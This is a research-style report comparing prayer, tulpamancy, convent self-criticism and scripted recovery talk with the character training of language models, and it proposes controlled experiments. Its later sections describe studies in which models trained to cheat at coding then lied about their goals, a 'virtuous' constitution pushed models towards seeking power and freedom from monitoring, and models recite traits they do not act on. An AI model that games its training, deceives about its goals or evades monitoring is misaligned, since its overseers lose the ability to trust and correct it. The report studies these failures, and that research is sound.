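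### Ideas about the mind in different countries

If people learn which thoughts to attribute to God, what they learn should depend on how those around them think about minds. Luhrmann tested this by interviewing 34 people from churches in California, 20 in Accra, Ghana, and 20 in Chennai, India. The churches were alike in having middle-class members and services in English, and in teaching that God is a friend who answers in the mind. People in all three places recognised God's voice by much the same signs, including spontaneity, strength and a feeling of peace.

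Their conversations with God were quite different. The Americans reported playful exchanges inside their heads. One complained to God about the saying that people are like onions, whose layers God peels back, and heard the reply, "I'm the onion." In Accra, God mostly gave moral guidance, often through the Bible, and one man explained that he didn't just chat with God: "It's business with God." In Chennai, people were more likely to hear from God through other people. One man was praying about whether to buy his wife a new phone when a friend offered a used one, which settled the matter.

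The groups also differed in how many people reported hearing God speak aloud: 35% in California, 45% in Chennai and 55% in Accra. Luhrmann links this to local ideas about the mind. Americans tend to see the mind as private and separate from the world, so a voice in the room alarms them. In Ghana, where many people believe that one person's ill will can harm another through witchcraft, the line between thoughts and the outside world matters less. In Chennai, people pay close attention to what their relatives think and feel, and some placed God's voice between hearing and thought, "not audibly, not in my mind, but in my inner".

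The percentages only weakly support this explanation. If four fewer people in Accra had reported an audible voice, the figure there would have matched California's. The people Luhrmann interviewed in Accra and Chennai were also mainly trainee pastors and church staff, who may hear from God more often than ordinary church members in any country. The gap was larger when Luhrmann asked Christian college students whether they had ever heard a voice when alone. In the United States 44% said yes, compared with 56% in Chennai and 90% in Accra. But the Americans in the interviews often worried about seeming crazy, and one said, "I just assume I'm nuts." Some of the difference may therefore come from how willing people are to admit hearing voices.

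In a later and much larger project, *Sensing the presence of gods and spirits across cultures and faiths*, Luhrmann, Weisman and colleagues (2021) ran four studies with more than 2,000 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They measured absorption and also porosity, the belief that thoughts and feelings can pass directly between a mind and the world outside it. In one question, they described a man who fell ill after his neighbour became angry with him, and asked whether the anger could have caused the illness.

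People who agreed more with such ideas reported more voices, visions and spiritual presences, and absorption had a separate effect. The pattern held for both religious and secular people, and in both long interviews and written surveys. According to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers identify two factors in experience of otherworldly phenomena* (2021), people in more secular settings, such as the United States and urban China, reported fewer of these events.

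The influence could run the other way, since someone who has heard a spirit has good reason to believe that thoughts can come from outside. Luhrmann and Weisman reply that children absorb their culture's ideas about the mind long before most people have such experiences, though they accept that each probably affects the other. Their reply works well for differences between countries but less well for two neighbours in Accra who grew up with the same ideas, since the one who believes more in porosity may do so because of something that happened to her.

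Culture seems to affect how people experience hearing voices even when they have schizophrenia. The New Republic's *Schizophrenia Experience and Symptoms Differ Between Cultures* describes another comparison by Luhrmann, in which half of the Ghanaians with schizophrenia said that hearing voices was a positive experience overall. Expectations about who might be speaking, unlike learning to pray, could explain this.

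### Making a companion by talking to it

All the Christians in these studies believed that someone was there to answer. Tulpamancers, who learn from each other through online guides and forums, try to create an invisible companion called a tulpa. Most don't start out believing that someone is already there, and they usually assume that the tulpa comes from their own imagination and shares their brain. If they too come to experience some of their thoughts as someone else's, belief in God can't be necessary for the change.

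Luhrmann, Alderson-Day and colleagues describe two ways of making a tulpa. Early guides recommended hours of visualisation, such as sitting with closed eyes and picturing the tulpa's ears. Many people now just talk to the tulpa about their day as if it were already there. Most of what the tulpa eventually says is in inner speech, and few people hear it aloud. The turning point is the first reply that seems to come from someone else. Many tulpamancers treat this as the tulpa's birth and celebrate the date every year.

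The same researchers compared tulpamancers and evangelicals with mediums, traditional priests in Ghana and Westerners who take the hallucinogen ayahuasca in Peru. Members of all five communities learn to recognise an outside voice by similar signs, often with feedback from more experienced members. In most of the groups, a thought seems to come from outside when it is sudden, feels independent of the self, seems meant as a message, and is louder and more vivid than usual. But Lifshitz (2022), in *Making Invisible Friends*, notes that tulpamancers judge by whether the reply surprises them, not by how loud or vivid it is. This is further evidence that a thought needn't be vivid to feel like someone else's.

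Lifshitz and Luhrmann also scanned the brains of 22 experienced tulpamancers and 25 Christians who were expert at prayer. The tulpamancers spoke silently in their own inner voice, listened to the tulpa, and imagined a friend talking. The Christians recited the Lord's Prayer, improvised a prayer of worship, and spoke in tongues, which they experience as God speaking through them. After each task, participants rated how much control they had felt.

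People in both groups said they felt less in control when the tulpa or God was speaking. Lifshitz's *Learning to sense God* reports preliminary signs of altered activity in brain regions involved in the sense of control and in telling self from other. The study is well designed because the imagined friend lets researchers compare the tulpa with a voice that people knew they were making up.

The scans can't show that practice caused the difference, because everyone in the study was already an expert. Perhaps only people who easily lose the sense of producing their own thoughts succeed in making a tulpa, while the rest give up and never join a study. The ratings are also self-reported. Luhrmann, Alderson-Day and colleagues warn that some people in these communities say they heard a voice, but closer questioning shows that they are only using the group's way of speaking. Others call a voice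 audible because they believe the speaker is real.

Following beginners would help with both problems. They could rate how much control they felt over the tulpa's voice and over an imagined friend's, once before the tulpa's first reply and every week afterwards. If practice only made them better at imagining voices, the two ratings should change together. If it taught them to experience one particular voice as someone else's, only the tulpa's should start to feel less like their own. The study would also have to count the people who gave up.

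## How people come to speak a prescribed voice as their own

Tulpamancers and Vineyard congregants learn to treat some of their own thoughts as someone else's. People can also learn to feel that words they first heard from a teacher or preacher are their own.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought everyone does this in childhood. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he argued that inner speech, the silent talk people use to plan and to comment on what they are doing, begins as conversation. For example, a mother helping with a jigsaw asks, "Where does the blue piece go?" Later the child asks the same question aloud while working alone. Over several years this talk becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent.

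Later research supports much of this outline. Young children tend to talk to themselves more when a task is difficult, and as they grow older the talk gives way to muttering and then silence. Many adults describe their inner speech as a dialogue, and some say it includes other people's voices. Researchers can't observe the silent stage directly, so it is harder to show that a particular adult's phrases become a particular child's thoughts. Unlike children, adults who learn a new religious or therapeutic language already have an inner voice, so the new words have to compete with it.

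### Rehearsed feelings in Cairo

Saba Mahmood's *Politics of Piety* (2005) describes two years of fieldwork among Egyptian women who met in mosques to learn how to live piously. The five daily Muslim prayers have prescribed words and movements, and the women wanted to have the right feelings while performing them. They assumed they would have to learn these feelings, and even the wish to pray.

In one conversation, a woman in her early twenties told Mona, a government clerk in her mid-thirties, that she couldn't get up for the dawn prayer. Mona asked about the rest of her day, including what she looked at and whether she insulted people when she was angry. The young woman said that she fought with her sister most days. Mona told her to think of God and not fight back. She predicted that the sister would eventually stop making her angry, and that the young woman would come to want to pray,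 until missing the prayer felt like missing a meal.

The women also practised weeping. They saw tears during prayer as a sign of great devotion, but tears didn't come naturally to most of them. A popular booklet taught exercises for bringing on tears. Some women imagined God holding them between his hands, and others pictured themselves crossing a bridge as narrow as a blade above the fires of hell. Weeping to impress other people didn't count as devotion, and some theologians considered it a form of idolatry.

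Mahmood calls the result the "spontaneous expression of well-rehearsed emotions". Musicians do something similar when they practise a passage until they can play it without thinking. Mahmood traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that doing just acts makes people just, as playing the lyre makes them lyre players. Muslim scholars such as al-Ghazali later developed the idea, and the women's booklets still drew on his exercises.

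Amal, an outspoken woman with a job, once thought that acting shy would be hypocritical because she didn't feel shy. A verse in the Quran about a woman walking shyly towards Moses changed her mind. She decided that she could create the feeling by acting shy until "your inside learns" to feel it too. Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil, saying that a woman is embarrassed at first but later feels uncomfortable without it. Amal was still outspoken when Mahmood knew her, though in a more reserved way, so a questionnaire about shyness might not have detected any change.

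The women believed that bad habits formed the same way. Umm Amal, a retired airline administrator, said that people who carelessly repeat a fault stop noticing it. She valued frightening sermons because they reminded her of such faults, as long as the fear led her to seek forgiveness and didn't leave her in despair.

Other pious women found this insincere. Amna, a medical student, had stopped going to the mosques for Friday prayers because so many people sobbed. After talking to them, she had concluded that many felt nothing and cried to earn merit or to imitate Abu Bakr, a companion of the Prophet Muhammad who was famous for crying at prayer. She thought people should cry only if they felt what he had felt. The mosque women replied, in effect, that they would come to feel it by copying him. Both sides accepted that some people at first cried without the feeling, but they disagreed about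 whether crying would eventually produce it.

Mahmood's evidence doesn't settle this. She sat in on lessons and private discussions for two years, so she is a good source on how the women understood their practice, but she knew about their feelings mainly from what they said. She also states in a note that she is less interested in what a person "really did" than in the ideals people held. Her account of Mona's advice ends with the young woman listening quietly, so we don't learn whether the woman ever got up for the dawn prayer.

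### Self-criticism in a Mexican convent

For *Jesus in Our Wombs* (2005), Rebecca Lester studied 18 postulants, women in the first stage of training to become nuns. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Book examines life of young nuns*, she spent nearly all day, every day, at their convent in Puebla for 18 months in 1994 and 1995, though she didn't live there. The postulants, aged 18 to 31, got up at 4:45, washed in cold water and prayed silently for two hours before breakfast. They needed a superior's permission to write a letter or make a phone call.

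Lester had expected women who took such a step to be sure of it. Instead, they felt that God was telling them to join but doubted whether they were right. Over time the doubt gave way to a sense that God had called them personally and that they had to answer. Luhrmann and Morgain summarise the seven stages in which, according to Lester, this happens over about a year:

1. Brokenness: the postulant comes to understand a sense of unease as God's call.
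2. Belonging: she feels part of the convent community.
3. Containment: she experiences her body as complete within the convent walls.
4. Regimentation: she learns routines that seem to make her unruly body more suitable for God.
5. Self-critique: she examines herself closely and blames her own faults for her broken relationship with God.
6. Surrender: she hands herself over to God, faults included, and feels that she exists for God instead of just doing things for God.
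7. Recollection: she feels truly present with God.

By the time the postulant starts to criticise herself in earnest, she has companions, a daily routine and a religious explanation for her unease, which she first took as a call. Through self-criticism, she comes to see the unease as also the result of her own faults, and surrender offers a way to resolve it. If Lester has the order right, self-criticism probably does little by itself. A woman who judged herself by the convent's standards on her first morning would learn what the nuns disapproved of but have little reason to care.

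Lester watched these changes as they happened, which makes her account more reliable than one based on older nuns' memories of decades earlier. But the stages describe women who come to feel they made the right choice. A postulant might go through the same self-examination, conclude that God hadn't called her, and go home. Without comparing the women who stay with those who leave, we can't tell which stages create a vocation and which are simply part of convent life.

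The women also had other reasons to stay. Lester argues that convent life offered a way out of conflicting expectations in a rapidly changing Mexico. A nun could live away from her parents and have a career, yet still see herself as a bride of Christ and a mother to the poor. A woman attracted to this life may gradually come to describe her choice as a call, even if the self-criticism has little effect on her.

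### A preacher's language in a listener's mind

In the 1980s, Susan Harding's *Convicted by the Holy Spirit* described how a Baptist preacher's way of talking entered her own thoughts. She was beginning fieldwork in Lynchburg, Virginia, among fundamentalist Baptists connected with the television preacher Jerry Falwell. She had arranged to interview a local pastor, Reverend Milton Cantrell, but he spent an hour and a half witnessing to her, that is, trying to convert her by talking about Christ.

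Cantrell gave Harding a role in his stories. He began with his own conversion at 15, after a fiery preacher "got down on my case". Later he said God had called him to preach while he was under a car changing the oil. God had talked while he listened, he said, much as he was now talking while Harding listened. He also spoke of what "we" know about God, as if she already agreed. His questions became more direct, until he asked whether she knew Christ as her personal saviour. Finally he told her that he had accidentally killed his 14-year-old son while operating a crane, and that he had found peace by accepting it when God asked him to.

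Harding narrowly avoided a collision at a junction while driving back to her motel. She stopped and asked herself, "What is God trying to tell me?" She describes this as speaking in her own voice, but in a language that wasn't hers.

Harding uses the incident to explain conversion as a two-step change. First, a listener begins to use the preacher's language in inner speech, perhaps while still disbelieving it. Baptists call this coming under conviction. Second, the listener becomes saved when they speak the language publicly as a believer. Harding took only the first step. She links this change to the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, who wrote that a word is "half someone else's" until a speaker fills it with their own intentions. Harding's account is close to Vygotsky's, except that the speaker is an adult who already has other ways of explaining a near miss.

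Her explanation also differs from the usual one, that a crisis makes people vulnerable to conversion. Harding notes that researchers have linked conversion to illness, divorce, unemployment and many other troubles, but that none occurs regularly enough among converts to explain it, and all are common among people who never convert. In her view, such events matter because they make people more willing to listen, though she herself was listening for her research.

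The incident is a single thought in one person's mind. Harding was dazed after an intense conversation and had been trying hard to see the world as Cantrell did, so his phrases were probably fresh in her memory. But she was alone, with no congregation to impress, and she felt that her standing with other academics depended on resisting belief. The incident is therefore good evidence that prescribed language can come to mind unprompted in private. It doesn't show whether such thoughts last or change what a person does.

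Cantrell claimed a much deeper change. He said that he had come to hate things he used to love doing, and that it was really Christ within him who hated them. He was 46 and was describing something that happened when he was 15. McKinnon explains in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that converts tell the story of their conversion in the language the conversion gave them, so the story is poor evidence of what caused it. Cantrell recalled an emptiness in his life before he was saved. He may have felt it at the time, or learned later that a conversion story starts with one.

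### Saying the right thing in treatment

In *Scripting Addiction*, E. Summerson Carr studied people who mastered a prescribed way of talking about themselves and used it to get what they needed. Over three years, she followed Fresh Beginnings, a drug treatment programme for homeless women in the midwestern United States. Traditional American treatment, as Gershon and Carr discuss in an interview, assumes that addicts are in denial, meaning that they can't see or read their own inner states. Therapists therefore trained clients to describe those states, and took healthy talk to reflect them directly.

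This gave clients a strong reason to sound healthy, because shelter, food, parole and even custody of their children could depend on how they talked in assessments, therapy sessions and self-help meetings. Experienced clients worked out what staff wanted to hear and learned to produce it, which they called "flipping the script". Suppose a woman had spent the weekend using drugs. On Monday she might tell her counsellor that she had felt a craving, recognised the shame behind it and phoned a friend. A convincing story like this could serve much the same purpose as a clean drug test.

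These women had clearly learned the language, since they spoke it well enough to add personal details and had their own name for what they were doing. Carr's study is strong evidence that people can talk fluently and emotionally about their inner lives without the recovery that such talk is supposed to show. Models that recite their principles without acting on them raise a similar problem.

The talk may still have affected the women. A woman could believe everything she had said about her addiction, relapse anyway, and hide it because she was afraid of losing her children. Carr argues that both honest and flipped accounts depend on the speaker's situation as well as her state of mind. Whether or not clients believed in the programme's way of talking, having to speak in such personal terms made it harder for them to criticise the institution. A complaint about the shelter, for instance, could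 sound like a refusal to face one's own problems.

The women in Cairo also began by expressing feelings they didn't yet have, so rehearsal alone can't explain the difference between the two groups. One likely reason is who controlled the rewards. Staff at Fresh Beginnings judged clients by their talk and helped decide whether they got housing. In Cairo, Mona asked whether the young woman kept her temper at home, and some women kept up their practice despite their families' opposition. But the clients at Fresh Beginnings were also dealing with addiction, which is hard to overcome however sincerely someone tries. And Amna suspected that some of the mosque women were also weeping for a reward, though one from God.

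### Changed experience or learned talk

Scholars of religion disagree about how to interpret people who say that practice has changed their inner lives. According to Luhrmann and Morgain, many anthropologists in the 1980s treated reports of spiritual experience as learned social behaviour. They cite Michael Lambek's 1981 study of spirit possession on the island of Mayotte. Lambek accepted that people went into trances, but he analysed the trances as communication and asked what made them understandable to others. On this view, a churchgoer who says that God has become more real to her is mainly showing that she belongs to the church.

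As Stromberg (2014) points out, people can communicate a conversion experience only through language, so the properties of language affect what both believers and researchers can understand about the experience. A researcher who interviews a convert hears about the experience and the community's way of describing it at the same time.

Luhrmann and Morgain take the other view. They build on Richard Noll, who argued in 1985 that shamans train their mental imagery until vivid visions come spontaneously. Noll had trouble finding examples of the training because earlier anthropologists hadn't looked for it. Luhrmann and Morgain also cite Mahmood, who could not treat the women's prayer simply as communication because the women worked so hard to change themselves. That effort suggests the women wanted more than to signal membership, but it doesn't show that they succeeded in changing themselves,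 since clients at Fresh Beginnings also worked hard at their stories.

In Luhrmann's trial, the prayer group got better at spotting letters. That is better evidence of a real change, but the task measured attention, and a person could improve at it without coming to feel that a prescribed prayer expressed her own thoughts.

Harding's experience suggests that the two camps are partly describing the same process. If inner speech develops from conversation, then learning how a community talks is one way to change one's thoughts. Cantrell's language gave Harding a new interpretation of a near accident before she had decided whether to believe it. The remaining dispute is whether the learned language still works when nobody from the community is listening, and whether it affects what people do.

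Researchers could test the first part by recording newcomers' thoughts before they join a church and for a year afterwards. They might signal each person's phone at random moments and ask, without mentioning religion, what the person was thinking just before the signal. If people had learned only how to talk at church, religious phrases should remain rare in these records even as they became common in conversations with other members. The records would still be self-reports, so some participants should send theirs to a researcher they believed shared their faith, and others to one they believed did not. The difference between the groups would show how much people were adjusting their answers to the audience.

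Researchers could study behaviour by asking people outside the community. If Mona's advice is right, the young woman and her sister should fight less. The sister could record their quarrels for a month before the lessons and several months afterwards, and researchers could compare her record with those from the families of women still waiting to start. Measuring the body's response to weeping would help less, because an actor who makes herself cry may also have a racing heart.

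At a programme like Fresh Beginnings, the best time to test whether clients had made its language their own would be after the rewards for using it had gone. Researchers could follow former clients once their housing and custody cases were settled, and withhold any drug test results from the staff. A woman who had only learned what to say would have little reason to keep describing herself in the programme's terms. If she still used them to deal with a craving when she was alone, she had probably made them her own, even if she sometimes relapsed.

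Convents would be a good place to study self-criticism, because everyone enters at a known time and some people leave. Researchers could interview each postulant every month from her first week, and keep interviewing those who leave. If self-criticism helps to create a vocation, it should increase before the sense of calling does, and this pattern should be more common among women who stay than among those who leave. If the sense of calling usually grows first, it is more likely that women learn self-criticism after deciding to stay.

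## Where the comparison with human practice holds and where it fails

Several writers have compared training a model to forming a person's character. Most start from Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just acts. None compares a model's conversations with a copy of itself to the kind of prayer Luhrmann studied.

### Habit, virtue and moral formation

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) compared machine learning to Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtue. Because both involve improvement through experience, it suggested that a machine that practises virtuous tasks might acquire something like virtue. It also proposed that the machine learn from self-reflection and from watching moral exemplars. In *EudAImonia*, Rusnak and Seals (2024) proposed a similar training recipe for language models, in which an AI supplies the feedback.

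*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows from meditation instead. Its long-term plan is to build the mechanisms behind practices such as mindfulness into AI systems, but its pilot test used specially written prompts, so it isn't evidence about training. Under another proposal, which amounts to a mantra, a model would learn to begin every thought with fixed statements, for example that it feels no fear and cares about every human being, in the hope that the rest of the thought would follow from them.

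Anthropic has taken the comparison further than most developers. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about the "moral formation" of AI systems. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* describes formation, in ordinary use, as shaping a person through repeated practice until the practice becomes part of their character.

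In *The Coming Flood*, one participant, Kadous (2026), compares a model's moral decline to a saying of the Prophet Muhammad in which a sin leaves a black dot on the heart. Repentance polishes the dot away, but if the person keeps sinning, it grows until it covers the heart. Kadous sees the same pattern in an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained to cheat at coding problems also began to lie about its goals. He argues that religions have spent thousands of years learning where such failures start and how to prevent them, and that Anthropic should use that knowledge.

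The saying describes how one kind of wrongdoing can spread to a whole character. It fits less well with the finding that training a model on insecure code did not have this broader effect when the user had asked for insecure code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, reads Claude's constitution as Aristotelian because it relies mostly on good judgement and contains few absolute rules. Aristotle called this judgement practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Rozenshtein says nobody knows how to train it.

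Other writers doubt that the training resembles moral formation at all. *Does Anthropic's Constitution really capture virtue ethics* argues that Anthropic's approach starts from principles and judgements of single acts, when it ought to start from character. A commenter on *Listing the virtues from Claude's constitution* objects that real virtue comes from practice, whereas training gives a model a list of traits and rewards it for complying.

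That is a fair description of Anthropic's 2024 method, in which Claude ranked its answers against listed traits. It fits the later work less well, because the rewritten advice and the stories contain whole cases with reasons. Human practice is also often less free than the objection suggests. The women Mahmood studied in Cairo worked from prescribed prayers and booklets of exercises, had a clear idea of the virtues they lacked, and also began by complying.

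### Testing the parallels

This report draws the narrower comparison, between self-dialogue and prayer or scripted talk, by considering the training experiments and the fieldwork together. The comparison does not appear in Luhrmann and Morgain's account of their trial or in the Open Character Training paper.

Amal, one of the women in Cairo, acted shy until she began to feel shy. The model's equivalent of her practice is giving relaxed answers to users, which it learns in the distillation stage, before any self-dialogue. Writing thousands of first-person texts about how relaxed it is looks like the closest match because it is also repeated rehearsal, but writing a biography is more like repeating the sentence "I am shy" than acting shy.

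Practising the behaviour isn't always enough for a model either. In Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments, training on examples of good conduct helped far more when the examples contained more ethical reasoning. This counts against the crude view that practice alone forms character, but not against Aristotle's view, since he thought a just person must also choose just acts for their own sake.

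The blog Astral Codex Ten compares self-critique to a person stopping to ask whether a plan fits their principles, and then dropping it or apologising. Both involve a draft, a standard and a revision. But a postulant in Lester's convent remembers finding fault with herself and may watch for that fault the next day, while Constitutional AI deletes the draft and the criticism before training. Lester's postulants also began to criticise themselves in earnest only after they felt they belonged to the convent, and the training has no equivalent of that sense of belonging.

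The danger of fluent recitation is the best-supported parallel. Carr's clients could describe their recovery convincingly without recovering, and models can describe a character that they don't show in their behaviour. The comparison requires no view about a model's inner life, because researchers can observe both what it says about itself and what it does. The causes differ, since Carr's clients had housing and custody at stake and knew what they were doing. A model can develop the same gap without such a motive, because training that rewards only certain sentences may change only those sentences. Both can be tested by observing what they do when sounding right brings no reward.

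Finally, some people respond to prayer practice more than others, and the same is true of models and character training. Gemma changed more than Qwen in the work of Dhoot and colleagues, so one could think of it as high in absorption. But researchers can measure absorption before a person starts to practise, and nobody has found a similar measurement that predicts which models will change.

Skill at playing a character from a prompt doesn't explain the gap that Dhoot and colleagues found, since their Qwen models could play the character too. It had seemed a good explanation because Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma, when only prompted, played its personas more realistically than Llama or Qwen did. Model families also differ in their training text, size and default persona, so for now this parallel is only loose.

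### Where people and models differ

| Shared feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The effect depends partly on attention, effort and belief | Training text changes the weights whatever the model attends to or wants |
| A starting point | A self, a body and a personal history | A default persona learned from text and earlier training |
| Correction | Relatives, friends and teachers, often for years | Scores, judge models and the developer's choice of data |
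| A voice | Some thoughts come to feel like someone else's | The model learns to say "I" as the intended character |
| Evidence of change | Mostly what people report | Mostly what models do |

Someone in the prayer trial could have let the recording play while thinking about something else. A model in supervised fine-tuning can't ignore its training text in this way, because each token it learns to reproduce contributes to the weight update. The contribution is larger when the model had given that token a low probability.

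This has an odd consequence for a model that trains on its own words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model describes itself as calm in 80% of its answers and impatient in 20%. If it trains on a large sample of those answers under the same prompt, it sees calm and impatient descriptions exactly as often as it already expects them, and the pushes cancel out. If p_θ(y) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text y, the average push at the start is:

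Σ_y p_θ(y) ∇_θ log p_θ(y) = ∇_θ Σ_y p_θ(y) = 0

The symbol ∇_θ stands for the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest. The result is zero because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

A real sample is limited, so some random drift remains. Any consistent change has to come from a difference between the conditions in which the model writes and those in which it trains. In Open Character Training, the main difference is the constitution, which is in the prompt during writing but not during training. If the constitution raises the share of calm descriptions from 80% to 95%, training moves the model towards 95% even without the constitution in the prompt. The low sampling temperature is another difference.

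People can improve without such a gap, as a pianist can by playing a passage again. Training on self-dialogue is therefore less like practice than it appears, and more like learning to do without a written reminder.

The starting point matters particularly to religious critics. The Catholic Herald (2026) quotes an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV writes that AIs have no body and "do not mature through relationships". Rozenshtein argues that virtue ethics traditionally assumes a community with shared practices and ideas of a good life, while Claude's users live all over the world and disagree about both. Kadous found the constitution too focused on the individual, with little about community or faith.

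The fieldwork suggests that other people contribute a great deal. In Luhrmann's interviews in Chennai, one man explained his conversion by saying that God had shown his love through the people he met. Others checked what they thought God had told them by asking for confirmation. A copy of the model is a poor substitute for such a community because it shares the model's knowledge and blind spots. Developers correct their models, but a score for an answer gives much less guidance than a friend who has known someone for years can.

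The difference in whose voice is speaking is more fundamental. Luhrmann's congregants learn to treat some of their own thoughts as God's, while character training does the reverse by teaching a model to speak in the first person as the intended character. Harding's experience in Lynchburg is a closer human case, because a preacher's phrase turned up in her own thoughts.

Tulpamancy also resembles character training, since tulpamancers build a character largely by talking to it. *When readers respond* (The Immanent Frame, 2015) quotes a tulpamancer who told Luhrmann that about 80% of her book on evangelical prayer would still apply if "tulpas" replaced "God". But a successful tulpamancer gains a companion without being replaced by it, while character training aims to replace the default persona, which leaves nobody for the new character to talk to. In conversations between copies, the model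 does read its own words as another speaker's, but the procedure doesn't train it to sort its own thoughts into two kinds, as discernment does.

The two bodies of evidence also measure different things. One measures whether believers describe God as more like a person, and the other measures whether a model's answers stay in character.

None of the training results shows that a model experiences a voice, its own or someone else's, and asking the models won't settle the question. Kadous reports that several people at the meeting had asked Claude whether it was lonely, and that it had said yes. When he later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to comment on his essay, it wrote that it didn't know. The Pope denies that AIs have any experiences, but the training results can't establish that either.

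### What the comparison is good for

The best argument for the comparison is that it has already led to a promising experiment. When Anthropic's researchers met scholars who study neuroscience and character formation, they kept returning to the role of mentors, who can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to do wrong. The researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an action with serious consequences and noted its own conflict of interest. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when the tool was built into how it made decisions.

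Anthropic gives no figures and hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing. A second tool that returned an equally long but irrelevant message, like the placebo messages Ding and colleagues used, would help separate them. The original tool works only while it is available, so it supports a character without training one. Even so, researchers got the idea from thinking about mentors, and the tool seems to reduce misbehaviour.

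Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended the meetings, makes the general argument in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that religious thinkers have studied moral formation for thousands of years, and that developers can try their ideas and keep the ones that work.

The saying about the black dot suggests one such idea. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same dishonest code, but in the second copy's training data the assistant would also admit the fault and repair it. If only the first copy became dishonest elsewhere, "repentance" in the training text would have limited the damage. The persona selection model also predicts this result, because someone who admits and repairs a fault is probably not a habitual cheat. The result therefore wouldn't show that a model repents as a person does.

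Some objections to the comparison concern its effect on people. An essay in Lawfare argues that Claude's constitution encourages readers to credit the model with human moral character, which may lead them to trust it too much. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that religious language around AI can encourage a tribal mentality and make followers more obedient to the industry's leaders. Cosmos Institute worries that Anthropic has a detailed theory of how to shape Claude but no comparable account of how Claude shapes its users, who may lose the habit of judging for themselves.

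The comparison can also mislead developers about what to aim for, because a trait that is good in a person may be dangerous in a powerful machine. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained models by critique and revision on three constitutions. The first described a generally helpful and harmless agent, and the second a virtuous agent that pursues excellence and values its autonomy. The third drew on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" to describe a subordinate agent whose goals humans set. The researchers tested what the models endorsed and what they did in simulated tasks.

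More training on the virtuous constitution made models more inclined towards attitudes and actions that would be dangerous in a very capable AI, such as seeking power or freedom from monitoring. The virtuous models were still especially good at avoiding ordinary harms, such as misinformation and illegal acts. The subordinate models were the most willing to help with ordinary harms but the least inclined towards the attitudes and actions that would be dangerous in a very capable AI.

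Some of this follows from the study's design. The virtuous constitution explicitly values autonomy, and some of the training data dealt directly with questions such as whether the model should increase its own intelligence. An account of virtue with more humility might have given a different result. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that the traits that make a person admirable will make a model safe. It is usually safe to admire a person who resists interference because one person has limited power.

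Human practice is a reasonable source of ideas for experiments on models, but it is poor evidence of how those experiments will turn out and an even worse guide to what a model is.

### An experiment modelled on the prayer trial

Luhrmann and Morgain had both groups listen to related material for the same amount of time, so the groups differed mainly in what people did with what they heard. Tests of self-dialogue have lacked such a comparison. Del Pinal and colleagues trained two large models on their own revised answers and a small model on those of another model, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell whether it mattered which model wrote the answers.

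A better experiment would vary who writes the text and whether it is a conversation or a document. Researchers could use one Llama and one Qwen model that have been through the distillation stage, and choose a constitution whose main trait shows in behaviour, such as admitting mistakes.

1. Each model holds conversations with a copy of itself about the traits in the constitution.
2. Each model rewrites its conversations as first-person essays that make the same points at the same length.
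3. The researchers train fresh copies of each model on one kind of text at a time: its own conversations, its own essays, the other model's conversations or the other model's essays. This takes eight training runs.
4. They train one more copy of each model on its own ordinary replies to users, written in character and of the same total length. This supplies the control missing from earlier work.
5. They repeat everything with several constitutions and random seeds.

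Both models have to write for both, because one may simply write better training text. Say the scores for good conduct, again invented, are 70 for Llama trained on its own text and 66 for Llama trained on Qwen's. That looks like a four-point advantage for self-written text. But if Qwen scores 60 on its own text and 62 on Llama's, Llama's text is better for both models. The advantage of self-written text is the average of the two differences:

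A = [(70 − 66) + (60 − 62)] / 2 = 1

Most of the apparent benefit has gone. This calculation removes any difference in quality that affects both models equally.

Some features of the prayer trial would need to change. Luhrmann and Morgain assigned people at random because people differ before they start. Copies of a model start out identical, so the repeated runs only have to account for chance in writing the text and training the models. Luhrmann and Morgain also had to keep participants from guessing which group was the comparison. With models, the judges must not be able to guess, so the researchers should hide which text each model trained on and choose tests where catchphrases can't reveal it. Instead of an interview a month later, the researchers could give every model the same unrelated fine-tuning and test it again.

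The tests should use situations that none of the texts mention. For example, a model fixing a program as an agent could discover that its earlier repair had deleted some customer records. Researchers can check whether it tells the user in its final report. They should also ask each model to describe itself, and score those descriptions separately.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| None of the four texts beats ordinary replies in character | The earlier gains came from extra training, and self-dialogue adds nothing |
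| All four beat ordinary replies by the same amount | Text about the character helps, whoever writes it and in either form |
| Self-written text wins in both forms | Authorship matters |
| Conversations win, whoever wrote them | The form helps, and developers can use whichever model writes best |
| Essays win, whoever wrote them | Documents work better, and talking with a copy is unnecessary |
| Only self-written conversations win | Talking with a copy has a benefit of its own |
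| Self-descriptions improve but conduct doesn't | The models have learned to recite |

If self-written text worked better, the researchers could have a third model paraphrase it while keeping every claim. If the advantage then disappeared, it probably came from patterns in the wording, as in subliminal learning. If it remained, it more likely came from the content, perhaps because a model fills in details that suit what it already knows.

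None of these results would show that self-dialogue works on models as rehearsal works on people. To show that, researchers would need a similar experiment with volunteers who want, say, to become more patient. Each could write an imagined conversation about patience and an essay making the same points, then spend a month rehearsing either one of their own texts or a stranger's. Relatives who didn't know which text a volunteer had would keep a record of quarrels at home. If authorship mattered for people but not for models, the comparison would fail on the feature that defines self-dialogue. If it mattered for both, researchers would have reason to look for a shared cause, though two different processes could still produce the same pattern.
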